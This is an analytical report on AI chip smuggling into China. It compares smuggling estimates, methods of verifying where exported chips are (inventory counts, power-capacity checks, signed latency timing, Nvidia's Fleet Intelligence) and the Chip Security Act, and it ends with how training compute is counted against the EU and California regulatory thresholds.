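In June 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Its simulation included two routes, one through the small sellers and one through cloud companies that buy large numbers of chips as a cover and send some of them to China. CNAS gave a 75 percent chance that only the small sellers mattered that year, a 20 percent chance that both routes did, and a 5 percent chance that this two-route model was wrong. The alleged cases have since shifted towards the cloud route, which Epoch associates with both Super Micro and Megaspeed, though much of that alleged smuggling dates from 2025.

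Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had simulated these routes before, and in October 2023 they gave even odds that a determined smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median for 2024 is eleven times as high, mostly because reporters had found much larger deals in the meantime. They warn that their method focuses on how smuggling could succeed and probably understates the difficulties.

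ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that 452,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025. This total adds the CNAS figure of 140,000 for 2024 to a median of 312,000 for 2025 from ChinaTalk's own simulation of 200,000 runs. The 2025 median was 240,000 until the analyst, Aqib Zakaria, raised the simulation's minimum amount of smuggling in response to the Super Micro charges of March 2026. Epoch's page dates the article April 2025, but the year must be 2026 because the article discusses these charges.

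Epoch recalculated the estimates in the same units:

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chip models. For 2024, CNAS included more of the older A100s, each equivalent to about a third of an H100. ChinaTalk counted every 2024 chip as a full H100e, and with Epoch's conversion its total would be about 415,000 instead of 452,000. For 2025, Epoch assumed that about half the chips were B200s or similar models, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. With ChinaTalk's mix, Epoch's 280,000 chips would come to about 404,000 H100e. The two estimates for 2025 differ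 by 168,000 H100e, of which about 92,000 comes from the number of chips and 76,000 from the mix of models.

The three estimates are close, but this is only weak confirmation because they share sources. Epoch took its 2024 seller numbers and sales volumes from CNAS, ChinaTalk started from the CNAS total, and all three relied on the same few newspaper investigations. If the CNAS range for sales per seller is too high, all three estimates are too high.

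ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e is part of its count of all the computing power available to China, which comes to about 2.8 million H100e. A companion ChinaTalk article also reached 2.8 million by adding up what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. This agreement is weaker than it seems, because the companion article first calculated a minimum of 558,000 H100e and reached 2.8 million only by assuming that the whole fleet runs at 20 percent utilization. At 30 percent, the total would be about 1.9 million.

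### Much higher and much lower figures

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. Tom's Hardware divided this by each chip's rated power to get about 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. In computing power, that would be between 2.1 and 3.75 million H100e, well above Epoch's upper limit.

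The two estimates may be closer than that. SemiAnalysis did not publish its chip numbers or say how it converted chips into power. If its 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of each server and the cooling, at perhaps 1.4 kilowatts per H200, that would be about 1.07 million chips. The SemiAnalysis figure also presumably includes some smuggling from 2026, after Epoch's estimate ends. SemiAnalysis says the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion, but the department has published no such figure. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* relays a Bloomberg report that US officials believe China has smuggled in at least 115,000 chips. Because that is a minimum, it is compatible with almost any of these estimates.

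Nvidia says diversion is tiny, and a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved "less than one half of one percent" of controlled products (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Epoch puts the world's stock at about 22 million H100e, so half a percent would be 110,000. The Super Micro indictment describes $510 million of servers reaching China, or roughly 29,000 H100e assuming the same mix of chips, which is well within Nvidia's figure. Nvidia's claim can therefore be true of the smuggling prosecutors have traced so far, but it is little help in estimating the total because it counts undetected smuggling as zero.

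On 30 April 2026, a day after publishing its report, Epoch AI added its smuggling estimates to its database of who owns the world's AI chips. China's share in that database now depends partly on the guess about the detection rate.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

Settling the Megaspeed case would improve the estimate more than another simulation would. Epoch's range for the case is zero to 111,000 H100e, which adds between zero and about 355,000 H100e to the total after it is multiplied by 80 percent as a discount and divided by 25 percent. An audit of the missing chips would remove much of this uncertainty. To reduce the uncertainty about Super Micro, prosecutors would have to show how many servers reached China beyond the $510 million worth they have described.

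Trade data offer evidence that does not depend on reporters. If smuggling explained all of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records, the gap would represent about 180,000 H100e at the ratio of price to computing power in Epoch's Super Micro entry. Smuggling through that one route would equal a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate.

Chips that are visible on the internet provide another kind of evidence. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, because Nvidia's monitoring software was open to outsiders. A program could scan for more, but it would find only the chips of careless operators, so its count would be a minimum.

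Serial numbers would allow a better estimate. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose investigators obtained the serial numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips from seized invoices and of 500 from photographs in Chinese listings, and 50 appeared in both sets. The estimated total would be 1,000 × 500 ÷ 50, or 10,000 chips. Both samples would have to be close to random, which smuggling evidence rarely is, but the detection rate would come from the chip trade itself instead of from tax evasion. CNAS has proposed a rule that would supply part of the data by requiring owners to report to BIS, with serial numbers, whenever more than 100 controlled chips changed location or owner abroad within three months.

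Random inspections would remove the need to estimate the detection rate. If BIS drew 500 overseas buyers at random from a complete list of sales and found chips missing at 15 of them, it could estimate that about 3 percent of all overseas buyers had chips missing, with a margin of roughly 1.5 points either way. To estimate the number of missing chips, it would need to sample large buyers more heavily, because a few of them hold most of the hardware. Inspectors would also have to get into the buildings and recognise dummy servers.

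## Checking that sold chips are where the buyer said

Investigators can check whether a buyer still has its chips by comparing its purchases with the chips on its premises, or by working out whether it has enough electricity to run them. They can also time how long each chip takes to answer a signal, a method that is only now coming into use. These checks apply to individual buyers, unlike an estimate of all smuggled chips.

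### Comparing purchases with chips on site

Inventory reconciliation works like a shop's stocktake. An investigator starts from the number of chips a company received and subtracts those it can account for:

unexplained = received − lawfully resold, returned or scrapped − found

Epoch uses the same subtraction to calculate Megaspeed's missing chips: 136,000 imported − 0 lawfully resold − 86,000 in Nvidia's catalogue = 50,000, or 37 percent of imports. The zero is an assumption, because nobody has published a list of lawful resales. The import figure is a minimum from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records covering the company's launch in 2023 through November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which relays Bloomberg's findings.

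A gap this large is hard to explain as clerical error and justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show that 50,000 chips went to China. Some could have been in a warehouse, on order for a building that wasn't ready, or at a site Nvidia's staff had not visited. A chip that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could also appear in both countries' import records and inflate the total.

The reported numbers also aren't quite consistent. More than half of the imports, at least 68,000 chips, were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells on their visits. That leaves at most 68,000 older chips, so the catalogue should have listed little more than 70,000 chips, not 86,000. Nvidia probably made the visits and the catalogue at different times, or listed some chips that its staff had not seen. Measuring the gap reliably would require an import list and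 a site count with the same closing date.

In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A count of deployed chips leaves out any that Megaspeed never installed, so it may not account for every chip the company bought. Evidence that chips were diverted is also thin. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, but his trade ministry was still trying to establish whether it had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Reuters reviewed documents on 110 internal Megaspeed contracts and found no record of equipment arriving in China, according to Sostav's *Megaspeed, оказавшаяся в центре скандала, заключила контракты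 на $13,3 млрд*, though a company diverting chips would have little reason to record that in its contracts.

Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its chips but did not say how many it owns, so outsiders would have nothing to compare the count with.

Serial numbers make a count much harder to dispute, and an inspector with the manufacturer's list doesn't need to check every machine. If a tenth of a buyer's chips are missing, checking 30 serial numbers drawn at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one gone (1 − 0.9^30). A headcount without serial numbers is weaker, because a buyer can move the same machines between sites ahead of the inspectors.

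Investigators can also work backwards from a chip that turns up in the wrong place. According to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), two Chinese companies listed Nvidia Blackwell equipment as loan collateral in public filings, and Bloomberg traced one rack to Gigabyte by entering its serial number in a public warranty database. Gigabyte later traced this rack, the one in Shanghai, to its Malaysian customer. The data centre project has links to Megaspeed's founder, but Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the rack. Even if Megaspeed did, the rack's 72 chips would explain less than 0.2 percent of the gap.

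### Electricity and floor space

A buyer that has no room or power for its servers must be keeping them somewhere else. In the Super Micro case, the Bangkok company OBON bought about $2.5 billion of servers. Engadget reports that officials told Bloomberg Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to house them. Anyone can check the 100-megawatt figure using a price per server, the power each chip draws, and two allowances for the power used by everything around the chip.

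Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that the Chinese firm Sharetronic sold about 300 servers with restricted chips to a subsidiary for $92 million, based on invoices, or about $300,000 each. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* reports that black-market sellers asked around $489,000 for a unit, a premium of about 50 percent. Removing the premium leaves about $326,000. The calculation below uses $300,000 for H100 servers and $326,000 for servers with the newer B200, and assumes eight chips in each.

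| Step | All H100 | All B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers bought for $2.5 billion | 8,333 | 7,669 |
| Chips, at eight per server | 66,700 | 61,400 |
| Power of the chips alone (700 W or 1,000 W each) | 47 MW | 61 MW |
| Plus half for the rest of the server | 70 MW | 92 MW |
| Plus 30 percent for cooling and electrical losses | 91 MW | 120 MW |

The officials' 100 megawatts is between the two results. Less demanding assumptions are a price of $400,000 per H100 server, 40 percent added to the chips' power for the rest of the server, and then another 10 percent for cooling. With these, OBON would have needed about 54 megawatts. That would still be hard to overlook in Thailand, which has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres operating.

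Nvidia disputes that the shortage of space was a warning sign. "A startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America," a spokesperson said, and added that a young company can use its servers to raise money for data-centre space. This is a fair reason not to refuse a first order, since many honest cloud companies buy hardware before their buildings are ready. The argument is much weaker for purchases of $2.5 billion over about two years, because chips lose value while they sit in boxes. A supplier could accept the growth plan and still ask for a signed lease before the next delivery.

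The same test raised questions about Megaspeed. US officials noticed that its imports didn't match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. In April 2026 its Malaysian landlord ended the contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. With the allowances in the table, that much power would run about 50,000 H100s or 35,000 B200s. If Megaspeed had filled the space, it had to move that many chips, and an inventory made before April would no longer show where they are.

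A program can run this calculation for each of a supplier's customers and flag those whose purchases exceed their known capacity. Someone then has to phone the landlord or read the lease, because a start-up may have space that appears in no public source. But passing the test proves little, because a buyer with a real 100-megawatt building could fill it with other hardware and send the controlled chips elsewhere.

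### Visits by officials

BIS starts an end-use check by picking a buyer, often because of a licence application or a tip, and arranging a visit with the host government, whose consent it normally needs. Officials take the export papers to the site, check the listed models and serial numbers against the machines, and ask who uses them and for what. If they can't confirm the buyer's account, BIS can refuse later licences or restrict the company.

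BIS carries out somewhat over a thousand end-use checks a year, but these cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to laboratory equipment, so only some involve AI servers. A visit shows only where the chips were on that day. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspections are effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and should be used for high-risk exports. Video inspections cost less, but a dishonest operator can more easily stage them or fake the footage with AI.

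In-person visits can fail too. US prosecutors allege that a smuggling group deceived inspectors on some visits, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A buyer can copy labels and cases, so it is safer to switch the machine on and have the chip prove its identity electronically, which can also be done remotely.

### Timing a signed reply

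Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server sends a chip a question and receives the answer one millisecond later. The signal had at most half a millisecond for each direction, so the chip can be no more than 100 kilometres away:

greatest distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

The server also has to be sure which chip answered. The chip therefore needs a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer stores in protected circuitry and that should never leave the chip. The server sends a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature made with the key. The manufacturer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature but not to forge one. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. If a computer in Malaysia forwards the request to a chip in Shanghai,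 the extra distance delays the reply.

The servers that query the chips are called landmarks. They must be at known locations, controlled by someone the regulator trusts, and close enough to the chips for the replies to be useful. One landmark places a chip inside a circle, and several narrow it to the area where their circles overlap. How close they need to be depends on the nearest border that matters. Singapore is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a reply that reaches a Singapore landmark within 19 milliseconds rules out mainland China and Hainan. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

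Most errors make a chip look farther away than it is, because cables don't run in straight lines, messages queue at busy network equipment, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. A reply that takes 8 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 800 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China if the server is in Singapore but not if it is in Hanoi. Queues vary from moment to moment, so the software can send the request many times and use the fastest reply. An operator can add delay but cannot remove it (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*), so a smuggler who interferes with the timing only makes the possible area larger.

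A few errors work the other way, and they matter more for enforcement:

- Allowing for signing time. If the regulator subtracts 4 milliseconds because the chip normally needs that long, a smuggler who finds a way to sign instantly gains 400 kilometres.
- Faster links. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious limit for a one-millisecond reply is 150 kilometres, not 100.
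- A stolen key. Someone who extracts the private key can put it in an ordinary computer beside the landmark and send the chip anywhere.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles and needs only a software update (Center for AI Safety Action Fund). A limit of 50 miles (80 kilometres) allows 0.8 milliseconds for the signal's round trip and any signing time that the regulator can't safely subtract. Meeting that limit is realistic only with a landmark in the same metropolitan area and very predictable signing times. For most buyers in Southeast Asia, a much looser limit would be enough.

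Other ways of locating a chip are easier to fake. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) distinguishes positions reported by the chip itself, positions inferred from its place in the network, and positions inferred from delay. A chip can report its position using a satellite-positioning receiver, but the signals are weak indoors and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. An internet address indicates the chip's place in the network, but a customer can hide it by routing traffic through another country.

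According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100s, and Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres. Google's case is much easier because it owns the buildings and has no reason to falsify the data. Smuggled chips may never respond, but some legitimate data centres are also cut off from the internet for security. A missing reply is therefore a reason to ask questions and perhaps send an inspector, but it doesn't prove diversion. The method doesn't have to be perfect for that purpose. IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators use location data to decide where to investigate.

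### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's chips have no built-in tracker, but since May 2026 the company has offered a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which sends readings such as temperature and power use to Nvidia's cloud. For the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it also produces cryptographic proof that the components are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The service also works with the H100's generation, but without that proof, so Nvidia must rely more on what the customer's server sends.

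Nvidia's tracking software estimates a chip's location partly by timing messages between the customer's system and Nvidia's servers. It is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, according to Reuters' reporting in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. That would usually identify the country. Nvidia has not published enough detail to show whether the timing is tied to a signed reply, which would make it hard to fake.

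Nvidia's monitoring service had little value against smuggling when it was voluntary because operators could decline to take part, as Jacobs observed in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery, but it has given no deadline and no penalty for refusing, according to TecnoAndroid and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

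Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. Even if all of them were B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, roughly 1 percent of Epoch's estimate of the world's stock. Megaspeed alone had imported more chips than Fleet Intelligence covered.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), a bill in Congress, would make such checks a legal requirement. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to send an amended text to the full House. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) likewise describes the bill as "ordered reported" by the committee, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* lists passage by the House and the Senate as still pending after that date. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, misleadingly says that "the US Congress" approved the bill for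 a full House vote that day.

The bill then advanced as part of the annual defence bill, and the Senate's version included it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final text agreed by both chambers, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of that report, both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. The Act is likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

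The Chip Security Act would also require less than its supporters sometimes suggest. The Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism for tracking exported chips, but timed signals, inspections of the buyer's site or written company statements could all satisfy the requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The committee's text does not force manufacturers to build in tracking or remote shut-off, and the Commerce secretary can waive some requirements to protect US competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The law's effect will therefore depend largely on the regulations that follow. If Commerce accepts a buyer's signed statement, the law will do little about buyers who lie.

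### Cost, privacy, security and foreign buyers

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory is better evidence than Foster's account that some form of location check is feasible. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found in September that timed signals were the cheapest of the permitted options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimates federal spending at about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, excluding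 spending by manufacturers and data centres.

Privacy concerns depend on what the system collects. A timed reply reveals a chip's identity and rough position, but nothing about the work it is doing. Supporters add that companies, not the government, would hold the evidence. This addresses the concerns well for a bare location check, but less well for a service like Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data on how heavily customers use their chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in a workshop report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, that poorly designed mechanisms could expose trade secrets or help governments spy on lawful users.

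Nvidia's main security argument is that hidden access for the manufacturer would also let in hackers. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," it wrote in August 2025, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It was arguing against kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. A chip that signs a random number accepts no commands, and the bill's text says that it does not require a kill switch. A more reasonable worry is that stricter rules will follow, since Foster plans to propose a law next year under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could operate. Any added software also gives attackers a new target. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that designers should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors'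 seals do, because no chip can be made tamper-proof against a determined state.

Foreign customers may not accept these distinctions. Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) notes that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its chips had location tracking and remote shut-off. No US law required either at the time. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether the bill would damage trust in American technology. Nobody has measured how many sales would be lost. For a buyer in Malaysia or Thailand, however, the alternative to location checks is no longer an unrestricted purchase, because most advanced chips sent there have needed a licence since November 2026. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could let the United States keep selling to third countries instead of extending controls to them.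 For an honest data centre, answering a signal a few times a month may be easier than waiting for a licence.

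## Calculating the compute used to train a model

A location check shows where a chip is but not what it has computed, and the laws on AI developers depend on how much compute was used to train a model. Developers calculate this total from their own records, which regulators can ask to see, while everyone else has to estimate it.

### The thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as amended to July 2026, still lists this threshold. A model above it counts as posing systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm to health, safety or society, and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

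California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its most demanding duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold from January 2027. Both follow President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, as O'Gara and colleagues note. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

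Leading models passed the EU threshold some time ago. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although the Act lets it change the number. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying it was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller firms and independent developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Using 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed, or $14 million to $21 million at $2 to $3 an hour, so the threshold could affect a well-funded start-up but few independent developers.

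### Counting from the hardware

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on how to do the calculation. The first method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. For 20,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent:

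20,000 × 7,776,000 s × 989 trillion per s × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is six times the EU threshold and about 60 percent of the American one. The run would pass 10^25 on its fifteenth day.

The number of chips and the hours are easy to establish from records, but utilisation is harder. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Monitoring tools often use "utilisation" to mean the share of time in which a chip was doing any work at all. By that measure, a chip can be at 95 percent while doing 40 percent of the arithmetic it is capable of. Putting 95 percent into the formula would give about 1.5 × 10^26 operations and wrongly suggest that the run had crossed California's threshold.

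The total also depends on number format. The European Commission (2025) counts every operation equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers, while TPP adjusts for bit length. An H100 can therefore add FLOP to the EU total twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. If the example run had used only 8-bit numbers and still reached 40 percent of peak, its total would be about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. In practice, developers mix formats, so a careful count has to split the run by format.

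### Counting from the model

The second method starts from the model's design. For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters for every piece of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or parts of words that the model processes. Predicting the next token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token.

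Meta published both numbers for its Llama 3.1 model of 2024, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's figure is also 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The company reported 30.84 million H100-hours for the model, so the hardware method can be checked against that figure. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so they achieved about 35 percent of peak, or slightly more if the hours include work after the main run. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its hardware examples. That assumption would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP here, which is 45 percent above Meta's figure.

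The short formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the passage. The Commission's footnote allows this if the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the passage length in tokens, a condition that any large language model meets. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on scaling laws, which the Commission cites for the formula, sets the condition on the model's width instead. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and the missing work is roughly:

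extra share = passage length ÷ (12 × width)

Llama 3.1 has a width of 16,384. With passages of 8,192 tokens, the formula misses about 4 percent, but with passages of 131,072 tokens it would miss about 67 percent. Developers train mostly on shorter passages, so the error is usually small, but a developer who relied on the footnote for extended training on long documents would undercount the compute.

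Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only a few of their groups of parameters, called experts, for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active count is the correct one for calculating training compute because the other parameters do no arithmetic for that token. It gives a total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, whereas counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

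DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3 on H800 chips, which have the same 16-bit speed as the H100. At the Commission's 50 percent utilization figure, that gives about 5 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Both methods put V3 below the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission can still apply the stricter rules to a capable model by designating it.

### What belongs in the total

When developers check a model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the European Commission wants them to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and leave out.

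| Computation | In the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
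| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Repeating steps to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the same model does both, generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on the 10 takes 60, so the total is more than four times the compute used for training alone. A developer can exclude the 200 units from the count by publishing the data, but competitors could then use it.

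In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, another program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. The annex has no separate rule for the compute used to generate the attempts. It seems best to treat them like private synthetic data, since the model writes them in order to learn from them, and a developer who leaves them out could miss most of the compute used in this stage. It is less clear whether the compute used to run the scoring model counts. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but does not mention the compute used to run one. If the scorer is as large as the model and reads every attempt, scoring could take about as much compute as writing the attempts.

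The hardware method also works less well for reinforcement learning. Chips spend more time waiting for data from memory when generating text than when training on it, so they usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed. A developer who applied one utilisation figure to the whole project would overstate the compute used for reinforcement learning.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to copy a larger "parent" model. The compute used to train the parent does not count toward the student's total, so the student of a 10^27 FLOP parent could gain much of its ability while staying well below 10^25 FLOP. Compute the parent uses to generate the student's training data does count if the data is private, but the amount is small. A parent with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. When models are merged, however, the compute used to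 train each one counts. If a developer averages the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

Large training runs often break down, and the developer restarts them from the last saved copy. The work done between that copy and the breakdown does not affect the finished model, so excluding it seems right, although the annex's only example of excluded work is failed experiments. The hardware records still include those hours, as well as calculations repeated to save memory, which can increase the arithmetic by up to a third.

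A company that fine-tunes another firm's model takes on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission expects this only in exceptional cases, according to its *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot know or estimate the original total, and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A firm that knows Llama 3.1's total can therefore use almost four times as much compute before the duties apply as one that cannot know or estimate it.

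California's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26-operation total but, unlike the EU's, does not list synthetic data generation or distillation. A developer could therefore honestly report different totals for the same model to EU and California regulators.

### Logs, notifications and audits

Developers have the best data on how much compute was used to train their models. The software that assigns chips to jobs records which chips each job used and when it started and stopped, and the training program logs the tokens it has processed. A script can add up thousands of jobs in seconds. But a large developer works on many models at once, so someone has to decide which jobs contributed to which model. An engineer can trace that for most jobs. Lawyers have to settle cases that depend on the meaning of "contributed", such as an experiment that staff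 first meant to discard and later used.

An EU developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before a run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before training starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and explains the method. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep counting compute, including any further training after release.

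The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A reported total of 8 × 10^24 could therefore represent an actual total of 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the actual total could be on either side of the threshold. This matters little for the largest developers, whose models are far above 10^25, but it gives a developer near the threshold a reason to choose whichever defensible assumption produces the lower total.

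The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. None of the reported questions was about training compute. There is also no official technical standard for checking a calculation, because the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

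An auditor could easily recalculate the total, but would also have to find out whether the logs are complete. Cloud invoices help because another company writes them. They give the chip type and the hours, which fixes N, L and H in the hardware formula and leaves only utilisation unknown. Suppose the developer in the earlier example paid for 43.2 million H100-hours and its logs account for 36 million. The chips may have been idle for the other 7.2 million hours, but at 40 percent utilisation they could have performed another 10^25 FLOP in that time, which equals the EU threshold.

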